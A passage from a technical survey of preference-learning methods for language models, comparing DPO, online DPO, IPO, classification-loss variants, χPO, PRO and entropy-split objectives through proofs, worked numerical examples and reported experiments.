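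New comparisons can partly fix this problem. In online DPO, as Shi and colleagues define it, people compare pairs of responses drawn from a distribution that changes with the policy. In the running example, this restores the 3 to 2 ratio of B–A to C–A pairs, so θ moves from 1.86 to 1.33 and J rises from 0.913 to 0.927. Online DPO therefore beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO in the bottom-right cell of the table, where Shi and colleagues prove that such an advantage is possible. It does slightly worse than reinforcement learning on the true reward (0.9269 against 0.9273).

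The remaining difference comes from the logistic curve. Shi and colleagues show that gradient ascent on J is equivalent to gradient descent on a squared error in reward differences, taken over pairs from the current policy. In the example, that error is proportional to 0.6(θ − 1)² + 0.4(θ − 2)², which is smallest at θ = 1.4. The DPO loss compares probabilities instead. The PILAF sampler corrects for the slope of the logistic function, but leaves an error that grows with the size of the rewards and with how badly the policy fits them. For a limited policy, this misfit never disappears, and Shi and colleagues give an example in which PILAF doesn't improve on ordinary DPO.

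They tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but did worse than online DPO when only the reward model was limited or when both were. When both were limited, this was probably because the reward model was more limited than the policy. The results are in the predicted direction, but they come from one small model and one dataset with three random seeds.

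### Why a policy may need more data than a reward model

Even when the reward class contains the true reward r and the policy class contains π*, π* may be harder to learn. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas each next-token probability of π* depends on an average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations. The token's soft value is β times the logarithm of that average.

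Suppose again that A and B begin with the same token. At β = 1, the soft value of that token is log 1.644 = 0.497. With the same rewards but a reference policy that made A and B equally likely, the soft value would be 0.620. What the policy must represent therefore depends on both the reward and the reference policy, and a simple reward can produce complicated token values.

Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. Each first token has d features, only k of which affect its direct contribution to the reward. The second token adds a contribution that depends on both tokens. A reward model can represent the two contributions separately, so its parameters for the first token have only k non-zero entries. In the policy, the first token's value must include an average over possible second tokens. That average can depend on all d features, so the policy's parameters are not sparse.

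With n comparisons, the squared error in reward differences shrinks as follows, up to constants and smaller terms.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, at most k non-zero parameters allowed | Upper bound k log d / n |
| Reward model, penalty on the absolute size of parameters | Upper bound √(k log d / n) |
| DPO, any estimator | Lower bound d / n, once n is at least of order d² |

For d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, ignoring constants, the first expression is 0.00007, the second is 0.008, and the last, which is the lower bound for DPO, is 0.001. A reward model fitted with the first estimator could therefore be about 14 times as accurate as DPO. The second expression, √(k log d / n), exceeds d/n whenever n is above d²/(k log d), which includes the whole range where the lower bound applies. The proven advantage therefore depends on the first estimator, which may have to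 search through many subsets of features. Shi and colleagues describe only the second as computationally efficient.

The construction also makes the favourable assumption that the estimator knows the second token's parameters in advance, and the proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens. Developers usually train reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, with no explicit limit on the number of non-zero parameters. The theorem shows that a gap can exist between two models with the same number of features, but the size of that gap for real reward models remains an empirical question.

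A second experiment with GPT-2 Large supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same fine-tuned model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, on both safety and overall quality labels.

### What explains the advantage of online training?

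Swamy and colleagues examined the same question at a larger scale in summarisation experiments, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 comparisons of short summaries of forum posts. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

Here a reward model labelled the new summaries, whereas in Shi and colleagues' online DPO the labels reflect the true preferences. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap.

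One possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training is that the policy's own samples make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. A test of this idea added prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of generated pairs, but the win rate barely changed. Online and offline runs used the same penalty for leaving the reference policy and still differed when given the same number of gradient steps, so neither a better penalty nor longer training explains the gap.

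Another possibility is that reward models benefit more from varied data. The original comparisons involve summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this dataset, online training from the supervised model only roughly matched offline DPO. But a round of online training starting from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy, although the reward model had seen only the narrow data.

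They also tested whether reward models generalise better than policies to new responses by comparing three models of the same size: an ordinary reward model with a single output score, a policy that scores a response by its log-probability, and a DPO policy that scores it relative to the reference. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate and the DPO policy the least. The order was the same when each model chose the best of many new summaries. The reward model's advantage on new responses may therefore follow from its advantage on familiar ones, which still needs an explanation.

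They favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple reward function may take fewer examples than learning the corresponding policy directly, even if both networks are the same size. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size.

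They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. In one test they asked for two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. In another they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written reference. Judging a summary by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test, while a second round of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

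Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither rules out other explanations. The two-word task also changed the training data, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries and chose the winners, and short answers leave less room for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model has to predict how well a summary matches a reference it can't see. If it predicts poorly, online training would fail regardless of whether writing is harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues fairly describe theirs as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

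### Limited capacity or limited data

All three groups attribute DPO's difficulty to the policy, and two of them describe the mechanism in almost the same terms. Swamy and colleagues point out that a policy's next-token scores are soft values, and that computing them from a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Shi and colleagues prove, in their two-token theorem, that there is a case where this makes the policy harder to learn.

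The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as data accumulate. Under the generation–verification hypothesis, enough comparisons would determine the policy, and the gap would close. Under the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe, the gap would never close, because even unlimited labels leave the policy with the wrong compromise. The constant gap in the summarisation experiments is compatible with both explanations, because Swamy and colleagues suggest that 93,000 comparisons are too few to determine the policy, and a limited policy class would produce a gap however many comparisons there were.

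Misspecification is also hard to reconcile with these experiments, because the reward models and policies had nearly the same architecture. If they could express the same rewards, the result of Shi and colleagues for matching classes would imply no gap, however badly both fitted the preferences. Misspecification can explain the gap only if a network with a single output score can represent rewards that a policy's log-probabilities cannot. Such a difference in capacity would account for the ordinary reward model's higher accuracy, but so would a difference in how easily the two learn.

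The two explanations also imply different remedies. If the policy's limited capacity distorts the fit, additional variables such as those in AuxDPO could correct it without new samples. If the difficulty is learning a complicated policy from too few comparisons, those variables don't make the policy simpler, and a separate reward model remains useful. Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way, other than two-stage training, to restrict the search to policies with simple rewards. Running AuxDPO and RLHF on the same comparisons, with several policy sizes and much larger datasets, would help distinguish the two explanations.

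## Hard labels and responses the data do not cover

DPO and RLHF share the optimum π* if the labels follow finite rewards and the compared pairs connect all the responses. In a finite dataset, the first condition fails when all the labels on a pair agree, because no finite rewards fit that pair best. The second fails when a response appears in no pair, because the labels then contain no information about it. In either case, the cross-entropy loss no longer keeps the policy near the reference, whatever the value of β.

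### Labels that all agree

Write h for the gap between the log-ratios of two responses,

h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ),

so that βh is the difference in implicit reward. If every label puts B over A, the DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−βh)), with h = h(B, A). At β = 1 it is 0.0067 for h = 5 and 0.00005 for h = 10. It keeps falling as h grows, so the best policy gives A no probability at all. With β = 10, the loss reaches the same values at h = 0.5 and h = 1, but it still has no minimum. A larger β makes the gradient fade earlier, which helps in a short run, but it doesn't change where training would end.

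Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. In the running example, labellers prefer C to A 88% of the time, so three labels on that pair all favour C with probability 0.68. If a pair has only one label, it is always unanimous. For a prompt with several responses, the loss has a finite minimiser only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other, which is impossible with two responses and one label. In practice the network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't widen the gap between each pair of responses independently.

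In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced this failure to the form of the objective. They also explained why RLHF may suffer less from it, although its reward model minimises the same loss. In practice, reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise the models. Suppose reward training stops when B's reward exceeds A's by 3. The second stage then aims for h = 3/β, which is 3 at β = 1 and 0.3 at β = 10, so a stronger KL penalty again lowers the target. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although a developer can still stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test their explanation with an RLHF run.

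### A general objective for preferences

Their general objective, ΨPO, rewards a policy for a transformed probability of winning. Let q be the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. The objective is

maximise over π: E_{y∼π, y′∼q}[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β KL(π || π_ref).

For fixed q, this objective is KL-regularised reward maximisation with reward g(y) = E_{y′∼q}[ Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) ], so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

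The logit, Ψ(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ), turns a Bradley-Terry probability back into a reward difference. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then g(y) = r(y) − E_{y′∼q}[r(y′)], the true reward minus a constant, and the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The optimum can differ when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example with five raters, B won every comparison with C, so B's average log-odds are infinite, while the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are finite.

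The logit grows without limit as the win probability p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.881 to 0.953 is rewarded as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.731, because both add 1 to the logit. Raising p from 0.99 to 1 gives an infinite reward, which the KL penalty cannot outweigh at any finite β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose Ψ(p) = p and call the result Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The reward is then the average win rate P(y ≻ q), as in Nash learning, except that the opponent is the fixed distribution q instead of the policy itself. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so no response's odds against another can increase by more than a factor of e^(1/β). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise says that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can dominate the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded.

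### IPO's squared loss

Like DPO, IPO avoids both the reward model and sampling from the policy. At its optimum, every pair satisfies

h(y, y′) = ( P(y ≻ q) − P(y′ ≻ q) ) / β.

One could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody observes P(y ≻ q). The dataset contains only labels, I(y, y′), equal to 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, when both responses are independent draws from q,

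E[ ( h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/β )² ]

differs from the desired squared error only by a constant. To see why, write h as a(y) − a(y′), where a is the log-ratio of a single response. Only the products of h with its target depend on the policy. With the label as target, the average product is E[ a(y) (2P(y ≻ q) − 1) ] / β. The difference in win rates gives the same expression, because win rates average one half over q.

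Each comparison supplies two terms, one with the winner first and label 1, the other with the loser first and label 0. Their average is

½ [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²),

where h now means h(y_w, y_l). IPO therefore regresses the log-ratio gap on the finite number 1/(2β). On a single pair whose winner receives a share p of the labels, opposite labels pull the gap both ways and the minimum is at h = (2p − 1)/(2β).

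| Share of labels for the better response | Optimal h under DPO, β = 1 | Optimal h under IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.731 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 0.881 | 2 | 0.381 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.490 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.5 |

Suppose now that labellers always prefer C to B, B to A and C to A, with equal numbers of each pair. For every β, DPO converges to a policy that always writes C. The IPO optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.382, 0.320, 0.298) at β = 1 and (0.003, 0.051, 0.946) at β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a uniform reference policy, 18,000 training steps and ten random seeds. DPO became deterministic at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β increased.

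In another of their tests, with four responses and β = 0.1, IPO favoured a response that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured one that beat one opponent 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. If all pairs were equally common, DPO's exact optimum would favour the same response as IPO, because that response has the highest average win rate and the balance condition for the fitted reward ranks such a response first. DPO's choice must therefore come from uneven sampling or unfinished training.

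Bounding the reward has drawbacks. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution. The sampling distribution affects the optimum even when Bradley-Terry is exactly true. In the running example with β = 1, the IPO gap between B and A is 0.215 when responses are drawn from the reference policy and 0.204 when they are drawn uniformly. DPO's gap is 1 in both cases if the policy is unrestricted.

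*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's fixed margin can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's order. The reference log-odds of C against A are −0.916. If every label favours C, IPO raises them by 1/(2β), so C overtakes A only when β is below 0.546. One would expect a strong penalty to preserve the reference order, but this means that zero IPO loss doesn't imply a correct ranking.

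### Smoothed labels and distilled rewards

Label smoothing is a smaller change to DPO. It treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong, and minimises

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

For a pair whose labels all agree, the loss is minimised at h = log( (1 − ε)/ε ) / β, or 2.20/β for ε = 0.1, so the log-ratio gap is again finite and controlled by β. But smoothing applies equally to all labels, including those from pairs whose labels already disagree. With ε = 0.1, it causes the same distortion as when a fifth of the labels were random clicks, and the policy again produces C too rarely.

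Reward-model distillation takes its targets from a separate reward model, r̂. Training minimises the squared difference between βh(y, y′) and r̂(y) − r̂(y′) on pairs of responses, which need no labels. If the reward model scores C 2 higher than A, the target is h(C, A) = 2/β. If the reward model is accurate, distillation keeps DPO's correct answer on noisy labels, unlike smoothing or IPO. When the labels all agree, the target is finite only because the reward model's fitted rewards are finite. The rewards of a flexible model trained for long enough on hard labels would also diverge, and so would the distillation targets. Distillation therefore preserves the protection that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to an underfitted reward model, without the reinforcement learning stage.

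### A family of classification losses

DPO and IPO both apply a loss function f to the gap βh. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generalises this by taking a loss for binary classification and replacing the classifier's score with βh. The function f must slope downwards at zero so that the first steps of training favour the preferred response.

| Loss, with z = βh | f(z) | Where training ends if all labels agree | Ratio of f″(0) to \|f′(0)\| |
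|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | No finite end | 1/2 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | z = 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops at z = 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | No finite end | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | Stops at z = 1 | 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | No finite end | 1/2 |

SLiC is an earlier offline method whose original version also includes a supervised term. The squared loss here is minimised at h = 1/β, so β = 2 in this table corresponds to β = 1 in IPO's original form. The Savage loss isn't convex, because a bounded function that falls from 1 to 0 can't be convex everywhere, although Tang and colleagues call the whole family convex.

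The equivalence between offline training and RLHF provably doesn't depend on cross-entropy. For any f in the family, the policy that minimises the offline loss is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that minimises the same f. IPO is thus equivalent to RLHF with a reward model trained by squared error, but not to ordinary RLHF, whose reward model uses the logistic loss.

Near the reference policy, a second-order expansion gives

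E[f(βh)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[h] + ½ f″(0) β² E[h²].

The middle term rewards preferred responses, and the last term pulls the policy back toward the reference. Their relative strength depends on the ratio in the last column, so DPO starts out like IPO with half the β. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so the expansion isn't useful for it. Further from zero, the policy's behaviour depends on the tail of the loss. The exponential loss has as much curvature at zero as the squared loss, but minimising it never stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses.

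The pullback also differs from the KL penalty. The gradient of KL(π || π_ref) equals the average, over the policy's own samples, of the gradient of ½( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) )², whereas the offline losses average a similar squared term over responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show, in a low-dimensional example built from Gaussian mixtures, that the offline term can have local minima far from the reference policy. During training on a summarisation dataset, the squared term and the KL divergence moved together while the policy stayed near the reference, but less closely at small β. While the policy was near the reference, the squared term varied from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30.

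One comparison of the losses used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge, with policies trained for 20,000 steps at many values of β. For every loss, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, and the peaks were similar across losses. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at β near 1, and most of the others did best near 10. In a second test, with PaLM 2 as judge of 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well once β was tuned. So an infinite optimum for hard labels doesn't have to make DPO worse in a finite run, though it makes the choice of β and stopping point more important.

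Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) report a less even result in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, where the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss on a summarisation benchmark. They attribute this to curvature. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to z is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.105 at z = 2 and 0.018 at z = 4, while that of the squared loss is 2 everywhere. A small excess in logistic loss can therefore correspond to a large error in the gap, especially for pairs of responses on which people rarely disagree. The two results may differ because of tuning, since Tang and colleagues report that the best β depends strongly on the loss.

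Agarwal and colleagues analyse many offline methods in one framework, where each method is defined by its loss, the base policy in its log-ratios, and any additional constraint. Their bound on the quality of the trained policy depends on the loss's curvature and on how well the data cover the responses. It compares the trained policy with a weaker standard than the best policy for online RLHF, because offline methods can't reach that policy in general. The bound also assumes that log-ratio gaps stay within a fixed range, so it applies to DPO only when something other than the loss, such as limited training, keeps the gaps from growing. In the same experiments, removing the reference policy from the loss reduced quality slightly but consistently.

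### Responses without labels

A bounded loss doesn't help with responses missing from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control the ratio of the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far either probability is from its reference value.

Suppose the dataset contains unlimited labels on A and B but none on C. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when π(B)/π(A) = 0.6 × e = 1.63. The loss depends only on this ratio, which is 1.63 for every policy in the table, so they all have the same loss.

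| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss on A–B pairs | J(π) with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.376, 0.614, 0.010) | 0.582 | 0.331 |
| (0.304, 0.496, 0.200) | 0.582 | 0.798 |
| (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.582 | 1.027 |
| (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) | 0.582 | 0.704 |
| (0.004, 0.006, 0.990) | 0.582 | 0.445 |

The KL-regularised objective has a unique optimum because it averages over the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to produce a response C that is not in the preference data, C appears among those responses and the KL term penalises the change. DPO never evaluates π(C), so its loss neither rewards nor penalises C.

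The on-policy objective still needs a reward for C. If the reward model was trained only on A–B pairs, the data don't determine its score for C. With A and B scored at 0 and 1, a score of 2 for C gives C the correct probability, 0.529, while −2 gives 0.020 and 5 gives 0.958. RLHF therefore produces a definite policy for each score, but the data don't guarantee that the policy is good.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the corresponding example for IPO, in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss because the dataset omits one of three responses. Their uniqueness theorem requires the dataset's distribution and the reference policy to give positive probability to the same responses. Real datasets contain a handful of responses per prompt, so they omit nearly every possible response.

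### Why both probabilities can fall

During DPO training, the preferred response often loses probability along with the rejected one. In the table, A and B both become less likely as C gains probability, without increasing the loss. Once π(C) exceeds 0.516, even the preferred response, B, is less likely than under the reference policy.

The effect of training on C depends on how the policy shares parameters between responses. If each response has its own adjustable log-weight, gradient descent on A–B labels raises B's weight and lowers A's by the same amount, without changing C's. Training ends at (0.304, 0.496, 0.200). If the policy instead has one parameter θ and is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ φ(y)), with φ = (0, 1, 3), the same labels require θ = 1 and produce the policy (0.094, 0.153, 0.753). A loses about four fifths of its probability and B about half, all to C, which nobody judged.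 If φ(C) were −3 instead of 3, C would fall below 1% with exactly the same loss.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, list explanations that others have proposed for the fall. One is that paired responses have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one lowers the other's. Another is that updates change the two probabilities at unequal rates. A third is a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected response moves probability elsewhere through the softmax. Guo and colleagues argue that these accounts leave out the loss itself, which doesn't change when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. The explanations are compatible, because the loss leaves this common shift unconstrained, while the network and optimiser determine how large it becomes during training.

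A fall in B's probability can be correct, since B is slightly less probable under π* than under the reference policy. But the loss would not penalise a policy for giving the lost probability to a terrible response.

Some methods add a cross-entropy term on responses to the loss to keep labelled text probable. The resulting value of π(C) depends on where the term's responses come from. If the term uses only the preferred response, B, it drives π(C) to zero. If it uses fresh samples from the reference policy, π(C) settles at 0.2. Neither value is based on evidence about C's quality.

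### A penalty that tracks coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for offline data even when the loss has a unique optimum. They measure how well data from the reference policy cover a policy π with the coefficient

κ(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ].

This is 1 for the reference policy, 1.75 for π* at β = 1, and 5 for a policy that always writes C. It is linked to the χ²-divergence,

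D_χ²(π || π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )²,

by κ = 1 + 2 D_χ². For a policy that always writes a response with a reference probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 6.9, while κ is 1,000.

The coefficient measures how far reward errors can spread. Let e(y) be the error of a reward model. Reweighting samples from the reference policy and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

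E_{y∼π} |e(y)| ≤ √( κ(π) × E_{y∼π_ref}[ e(y)² ] ).

A reward model can be accurate on average over the reference policy's responses and still be badly wrong on the responses the trained policy is likely to produce. Penalising the trained policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy limits that error directly.

The χPO algorithm modifies DPO by replacing log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y), with z + log z. It also clips the resulting difference in implicit reward to a fixed range. The new function corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the χ²-divergence and the KL divergence. The χ² term discourages the policy from shifting probability to responses the data do not cover. The KL term, which can have a much smaller weight, keeps every probability positive. Without it, the optimum can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula that recovers rewards from the policy no longer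 holds.

Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 and every other response 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum gives it a probability of 69%, because its weight is multiplied by e^10, about 22,000, before normalising. Under the mixed penalty, its probability rises only to about 0.09%. Huang and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and R, the mixed penalty limits π/π_ref to roughly 1 + R/β, while under KL alone it can grow like e^(R/β). The mixed penalty also limits how much good responses gain. In the running example at β = 1, its optimum is (0.326, 0.335, 0.339), so C gets 34% instead of 53%.

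The main theorem for χPO assumes that the labels follow Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and R and that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair. The policy class must contain the optimum under the mixed penalty, and implicit reward differences must never exceed a bound V. For a class of |Π| policies and n comparisons, and with a suitable β, the average true reward then falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy π_c by at most a constant times

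V e^(2R) √( κ(π_c) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover π_c, not on the worst-covered policy in the class. Bounds for DPO depend on the latter.

For rewards between 0 and 2, the factor e^(2R) is about 55, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 3,000. Huang and colleagues describe this factor as a feature of the Bradley-Terry model that also appears in earlier bounds. The best β also depends on κ(π_c), and a developer who picks β without knowing κ(π_c) gets a bound that grows with κ(π_c) instead of its square root.

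In one example of this gap, a common response has reference probability 1/2 and true reward 0.5. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n). One has reward 1 and the other 0, and which is which must be learned from the labels. All other responses have reward 0. For large n, a dataset of n pairs contains neither rare response about 14% of the time, and the fit may then pick the wrong one.

| n = 100, β = 0.1, wrong reward function | Common response | Wrong rare response | Average true reward |
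|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 0.401 | 0.596 | 0.201 |
| χPO | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.467 |

DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the best one. A larger β would prevent this but would also keep the policy too close to the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that no β makes DPO competitive in a more elaborate version of the example. They also show that adding a response cross-entropy to DPO doesn't give the same guarantee as χPO unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

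The new link function does not by itself determine π(C) when only A–B labels exist, because one equation relating A and B still leaves one probability free. The bound V restricts that probability. With β = 1 and V = 4, twice the range of rewards in the running example, π(C) can lie anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.53. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the pairs come from the reference policy, which would eventually produce C. For preferences that no reward can explain, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single comparison policy isn't enough for any algorithm.

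### Separating the labels from the restraint

Guo and colleagues address missing responses by splitting the DPO loss into a part that needs labels and a part that doesn't. The split follows from the identity log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z. For one pair with label probability p and z = βh, the expected loss is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½) z + KL(½ || σ(z)) + log 2,

where KL(½ || σ(z)) compares a fair coin with the predicted preference. Averaging over independent pairs from q gives, up to a constant,

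−β E_{y∼q}[ s(y) log π(y) ] + ½ E_{y,y′∼q}[ KL(½ || σ(βh(y, y′))) ], with s(y) = P(y ≻ q) − ½.

The first term, called the optimizer, raises the probability of responses with above-average win rates and lowers that of the others. The second, the regularizer, is smallest when h = 0 for every pair. If q covers every response, that happens only at π = π_ref.

Ordinary DPO estimates both the optimizer and the regularizer from labelled pairs. The regularizer then leaves out every response outside the dataset, and Guo and colleagues say this is why DPO doesn't control absolute probabilities. The optimizer doesn't control them either. Its scores average zero over the dataset, so multiplying the probabilities of A and B by the same factor leaves the optimizer unchanged. Controlling absolute probabilities requires comparing labelled responses with unlabelled ones, which the regularizer can do because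 it needs no labels.

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) addresses this by keeping the full regularizer and giving it a separate weight. At the optimum, if it exists, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio π/π_ref, so they keep their relative probabilities. To avoid summing over all responses, PRO groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses and takes almost no computation.

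For pairwise labels, a particular choice of weight makes PRO equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons against the hyper response, each labelled by a coin toss. In the A–B example, C is the hyper response. At β = 1, with 90% of the sampling weight on the labelled responses, the optimum is (0.326, 0.472, 0.202). The free probability is now fixed near its reference value, and the gap between B and A shrinks from 1 to 0.88. The coin tosses also keep the gap finite when labels are hard. If every label favours B, the gap settles at 2.67 instead of growing forever. But the coin tosses are only a precaution and don't reflect people's preferences, since people in this example would prefer C to either A or B.

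In a language model, the labelled responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability close to 1 under both policies. Its log-ratio is therefore almost zero, and each comparison with it pulls a labelled response towards that response's reference probability. Grouping the unlabelled responses removes the guarantee that they keep their relative probabilities, so the policy could move most of its probability to one bad unlabelled response without increasing the loss. Guo and colleagues regard this as a lesser problem, because the group's total probability is fixed and most of its members start with extremely low probabilities. But when the total is almost 1, fixing it only weakly restricts any single response.

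In the PRO experiments, PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses. The experiments trained Pythia-6.9B on the Anthropic-HH dataset at β = 0.1 and used growing response length as a sign that the policy was exploiting its objective. Under DPO, responses became much longer and the win rate dropped, while under PRO both measures stayed near their initial values. Length is only an indirect sign, and average response length also rose from 113.6 to 235.6 under Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from DPO's contrast between pairs.

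They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β. The pairwise version of PRO matched or beat DPO on most benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 29.0 against DPO's 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on the ARC science questions, 61.8 to 61.3.

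The clearest evidence for giving the regularizer its own weight comes from an experiment on a dataset of single responses marked good or bad, with 99% of the good ones removed. PRO initially won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold did not fix this. Raising the regularizer's weight from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% that PRO had reached with the full dataset.

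## Separate coefficients for entropy and reference cross-entropy

The KL penalty's single coefficient, β, controls two effects. Since KL(π || π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π), a larger β favours both responses that are likely under the reference policy and a policy that spreads its probability widely. A developer who wants more variety must therefore accept a stronger pull towards the reference.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each half its own coefficient. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

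E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

which is the ordinary objective when α = β. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, had already proposed the same split under the name H-DPO. They mostly wanted less entropy, while Slocum and colleagues wanted more.

### The optimum and its loss

Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − α log π(y) ].

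As with the ordinary penalty, the bracket must be the same for every response at the optimum. Solving for π(y) and normalising gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp( r(y)/α ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp( r(y)/α ).

Substituting this back gives J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π || π*). For any α > 0, training is therefore still a reverse-KL projection, but onto a different target distribution.

The same objective can take two other forms. It equals the ordinary objective with coefficient β plus an entropy bonus,

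E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref) + (α − β) H(π),

and it also equals the ordinary objective with coefficient α and the reward r(y) − (α − β) log π_ref(y). In the second form, setting α above β adds a bonus for responses that the reference policy rarely writes. At α = 2 and β = 1, the bonus is 0.693 for A and 1.609 for C.

DPO's change of variables works as before. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = α log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + α log Z,

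and the last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The loss becomes

L(π) = −E[ log σ( α log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) ) ].

Omura and colleagues point out that the implementation only requires changing the coefficient on the trained policy's log-probabilities. Under the same assumptions that make DPO and RLHF agree, this loss agrees with the split objective, provided the policy class contains the new target.

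Training starts differently because the implicit reward at π = π_ref is (α − β) log π_ref(y) instead of zero. At α = 2 and β = 1, the untrained policy predicts that 71% of labellers prefer A to C, and the first updates have to undo this. The offset can be large for long responses. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reference log-odds between paired responses had a standard deviation of about 47, so even α = 0.12 with β = 0.1 shifts the predicted log-odds for a typical pair by almost 1.

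### What each coefficient controls

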